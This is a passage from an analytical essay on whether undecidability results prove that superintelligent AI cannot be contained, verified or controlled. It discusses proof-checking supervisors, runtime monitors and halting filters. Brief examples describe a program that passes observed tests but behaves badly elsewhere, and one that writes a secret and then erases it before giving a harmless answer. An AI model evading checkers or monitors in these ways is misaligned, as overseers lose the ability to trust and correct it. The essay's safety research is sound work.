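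Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that people want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. They point out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. This is right about any single question, but HaltHarm is also a particular program. Their other reply deals with HaltHarm better. They say developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary.

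A defender of the theorem can answer that running code is part of what makes AI agents useful. Developers would not have to give this up completely, because, as the interpreter shows, an agent can run any computation safely if the code it runs has no way to perform the harmful operation.

CSER also says that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Programs that nobody can predict in practice seem to arise more easily. Nobody designed Antihydra, for example, and nobody has proved whether it halts.

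Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricting programs and inputs cannot help with superintelligence. They write that formal verification, in which people prove that a program meets a specification, has been used for tasks such as train scheduling but works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. A superintelligent machine would be written in a Turing-complete language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think this is unavoidable if such machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

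A program can be verified even if it is written in a general-purpose language and accepts any input. The developers of seL4 wrote it in C, and their proof covers every request that an application can make. A program that accepts any input and always prints the same sentence is even easier to verify. The difficulty depends on what a program does with its input, and especially on whether it runs the input as code. The theorem does not show that every AI system that could help to end poverty would be too complex to verify, although this may be true.

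The journal version also uses busy beavers to convey how hard containment would be, citing about 40 five-state machines that no one had yet proved to halt or run forever. The Busy Beaver Challenge has since settled them all.

Alfonseca and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion. They note that we run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident "for all practical purposes" that these are not the troublesome cases. They write that computability theory cannot settle whether we could be equally confident about a superintelligence. The Max Planck Society's press release about the paper had a much bolder headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, but its text says only that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would cause harm.

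### Whether intelligence is an undecidable trait

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that we might not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They argue that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide whether a program displays superintelligence.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, not how it does so. Intelligence plausibly depends on speed, because a version of ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent. Containment also depends on how a program works, because a program could write a secret on its tape, where an observer might read it, then erase it and give a harmless answer. Fox concludes that it remains unproven whether these traits are decidable.

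Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not apply to traits like these, but a direct reduction often works. The HaltHarm proof does not use Rice's theorem. Kang and Kim's reduction for programs that break out also works for containment in Fox's sense, using a program that runs e on x and then writes a secret on its tape.

A similar method works for intelligence with a time limit. Given an intelligent program M, we can build a new program that, on an input of length n, first runs e on x for n steps. It then answers as M would if e has not stopped, and returns nonsense otherwise. If e never stops, the new program gives the same answers as M, slightly later. If e does stop, the new program fails on every sufficiently long input. So intelligence is still undecidable, unless its definition leaves no time to spare or ignores failures on long inputs.

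People might still be able to recognise a superintelligent machine. Fox stresses that Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from deciding particular cases, and people could also learn a great deal by testing a machine on hard problems.

### One fixed system, and systems that change

For a fixed AI system and a precise safety rule, whether the system always follows the rule is a single yes-or-no question. It is decidable in the trivial sense described earlier, but this does not help anyone find the answer. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that any suitable set of axioms leaves some true statements about safety unprovable. This does not show that the safety of any particular AI system cannot be proved.

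Gumbau Mezquita's better argument is that an advanced AI system may rewrite itself. Let Φ be a computable rule that turns each program into its next version. For certain rules Φ, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

Gumbau Mezquita draws two conclusions from this theorem. No algorithm can decide whether a system's next version will be safe, even if we know that the current version is safe. And an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

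A simple example shows that neither conclusion follows. Call a program safe if it halts on every input and never returns 7. Let Φ turn each program into a next version that ignores its input, runs the old program on 0, and returns the result plus 2. This rule meets the conditions of the theorem. For example, a program that always returns 5 is safe, but its next version always returns 7.

If we know that a program is safe, however, we can easily decide whether the next version will be safe by running the program on 0 and checking whether it returns 5. A program can also stay safe forever while what it computes changes at every step. For example, a program that always returns 0 turns into programs that always return 2, then 4, then 6 and so on, and it never returns 7 because all these numbers are even. The theorem's undecidability comes from programs whose present safety we cannot decide.

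A different rule does support the first conclusion. Under this rule, each new version runs the old one on 0, treats the result as a pair (e, x), runs e on x, and then deletes a file. A starting program that only returns a pair is safe, but the next version is safe exactly when e runs forever on x. No procedure can therefore decide, for every such starting program, whether the next version will be safe.

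This rule turns a program's output into new code that can delete files. Developers could instead have a separate checker install a new version only if it comes with a valid proof of safety. Every installed version would then be safe, as long as the checker stayed in place and worked correctly, but the checker would reject some safe improvements.

### AI built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned with what people want. They propose building AI from parts with proven properties, using only operations that preserve those properties. They assume people have already written a judge function J(i, o), a program that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. A system is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input.

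An ordinary neural network always stops, because it has finitely many layers and each performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has L bits, we could run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge each time. This makes alignment decidable, but an input of only 1,000 bits gives about 10³⁰¹ cases to check.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge alongside the network. If the judge rejects an output, a filter replaces it with one the judge accepts. This works for any model that always stops, and nobody has to check all the inputs in advance. The replacement may be less useful than the original output, and every answer takes longer.

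Making halting decidable also makes other non-trivial properties decidable, as they write, but only for one input at a time, because we can run the system and look at the result. The claim is false for all inputs together if inputs can be arbitrarily long. For example, LOOP programs always halt, but no algorithm can decide which of them always return 0. Checking every input works only because the inputs have a fixed length.

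A system that halts is not necessarily safe, since a program can delete a file and then stop. Melo and colleagues agree that their halting constraint makes alignment decidable but does not guarantee that a system is aligned.

Agents raise another problem. Each call to a language model can end after a fixed number of steps, but an agent calls the model again and again, and this loop may never end. A judge that examines one output at a time also provides no guarantee about what a series of outputs does together. To make the loop end, Melo and colleagues suggest either a step counter or a score that falls with time:

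U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that keeps rising and eventually exceeds every reward.

A counter that ends the run guarantees halting, but the score guarantees it only if the system acts to maximise the score. That can't be assumed here, because Melo and colleagues begin by asking whether an AI pursues the objective its developers specified.

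Gumbau Mezquita objects to their proposal using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any Turing machine, we can write a logical sentence that describes a complete run that halts. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when the machine halts. So no procedure can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures, because it could then also identify every machine that runs forever. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a safety guarantee has to cover all possible finite hardware, so checking one finite, halting system at a time is not enough. Checking even one such system may be PSPACE-hard.

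Real hardware has a maximum size, however, and there are only finitely many configurations up to that size, so the problem is decidable. The computation needed to check them all is still a serious obstacle. We may also find a single proof that covers every size, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a procedure that succeeds for all sentences.

### Checkers that may refuse

The theorem depends on the requirement that the function Control allow every harmless run. Without it, a sound checker could refuse HaltHarm on every input, or allow it only when T is on a list of machines that people have proved never stop. Pérez-Acle, whose safety result builds on the same reduction, states that this result does not show that gatekeeping is hopeless or that deployed agents fail, and that it gives no probability of harm.

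The journal version of the containment paper says that in the best case we would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. It cites Köhler and colleagues, but their bounds for dense encodings show that a procedure that always answers cannot keep its error rate arbitrarily small at all large program sizes. A checker that may refuse to answer need never approve a harmful program, which is the error that matters most for safety.

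The best reply is that such a checker might refuse everything useful. Alfonseca and colleagues warn that the most secure containment could make an AI useless. The theorems do not show how much a good checker would have to refuse. That depends on the systems people build and the proofs they can find.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a practical checker can be fooled. A checker that approves any system that behaves correctly on a finite set of observed inputs will also approve one that behaves correctly on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but a checker that reads the program can require a proof that covers all inputs and reject a program that has only passed tests.

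Gumbau Mezquita argues that using a second AI to supervise the first does not help, because the supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises and would therefore need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be much simpler, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A small program that always stops can verify a proof about a much more complex program, as Keel does for eBPF programs. People still have to trust the proof checker and the hardware, but they do not need an endless series of supervisors.

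### Time limits, and blocking harm as it happens

If HaltHarm may run for at most t steps, we can decide whether it reaches HarmHumans() by simulating it for that long. Defenders of the impossibility claims point out that an always-correct check can take about as long as the run itself, as Pérez-Acle's budget theorem shows. They also note that a simulation has to reproduce whatever the system would receive from the outside world, and that a program can stop on time after sending a message that causes harm a year later.

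Gumbau Mezquita adds that if a new version of a system starts work while it is still being checked, it acts unverified until the check is complete. Making the system wait would avoid this but slow it down.

People can also prevent some kinds of harm without predicting them. In the proof, HarmHumans() is an explicit operation. A monitor could let HaltHarm run T for as long as it takes, and block HarmHumans() if the program ever reaches it. This would prevent harm for any T and I, without the monitor having to decide whether T stops. So the theorem rules out perfect prediction of harm but not prevention, even for the program in its proof. The filter that Melo and colleagues propose works similarly.

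An obvious objection is that real harm rarely comes as one recognisable operation. The same answer can be harmless when given to one reader and dangerous when given to another, and several actions can together do damage that none would do alone. I think this objection is much stronger than the theorem, but it concerns recognising harm and would be just as strong if the halting problem were decidable.

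### Yampolskiy's wider claim

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He concludes that this problem has no solution, and that we can hope only for safer AI, not completely safe AI.

Yampolskiy focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for the hardest case would also work for easier ones. But proving that the hardest case is impossible to solve does not prove that easier cases are. The full halting problem is undecidable, but halting is trivially decidable for LOOP programs because they always halt. Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and leaves the average and easy cases for later work.

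Yampolskiy argues that the worst case matters because advancing technology will eventually force us to face it, and because partial safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Computability theory cannot establish these claims about the future and acceptable risk.

Yampolskiy also argues that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the problem is unsolvable. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the feeling that "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy aims for a proof, but "safely in control" would need a much more exact definition before anyone could prove that such control is impossible.

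Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. But a system can meet a requirement without being predictable. For example, we might prove that a chess program makes only legal moves without being able to predict which move it will make. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Even if they do, we may be able to prove that they never behave in certain ways.

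### Obstacles other than undecidability

Verifying an AI system would be difficult even without the halting problem. The table shows which obstacles would remain if every system, input and run had a size limit, and which would remain if we had the imaginary device that correctly answers every question about H.

| Obstacle | Remains with size limits | Remains with a device for H |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure can decide every case | no | no |
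| There are too many cases to check | yes | no |
| Nobody has defined harm exactly | yes | yes |
| Nobody can model the world exactly | yes | yes |

Checking a neural network input by input is hard mainly because there are so many inputs. If we had a device that could decide whether any program halts, we could write a program that tries every input and stops at the first output judged unacceptable, then use the device to find out whether that program ever stops. Without such a device, we need a shortcut, and Melo and colleagues point to a method that divides a network's possible inputs into regions within which the network behaves linearly. They describe checking these regions as more tractable than checking every input.

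Any proof about harm first requires a definition of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that people can state a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty of their filter is defining the judge function. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property harms them. Leben also asks how likely harm has to be before it counts, since almost any action could lead to some harm.

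Even with a definition of harm, we would have to predict what a system's outputs do in the world. The containment proof avoids this problem by making harm a built-in operation. For a real system, the effect of an answer depends on who reads it and what they do next, so a proof about the program can cover that effect only by making assumptions about people. CSER concedes a related point at the end of its reply, that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when they are predictable in principle, and that this is "a great potential source of risk".
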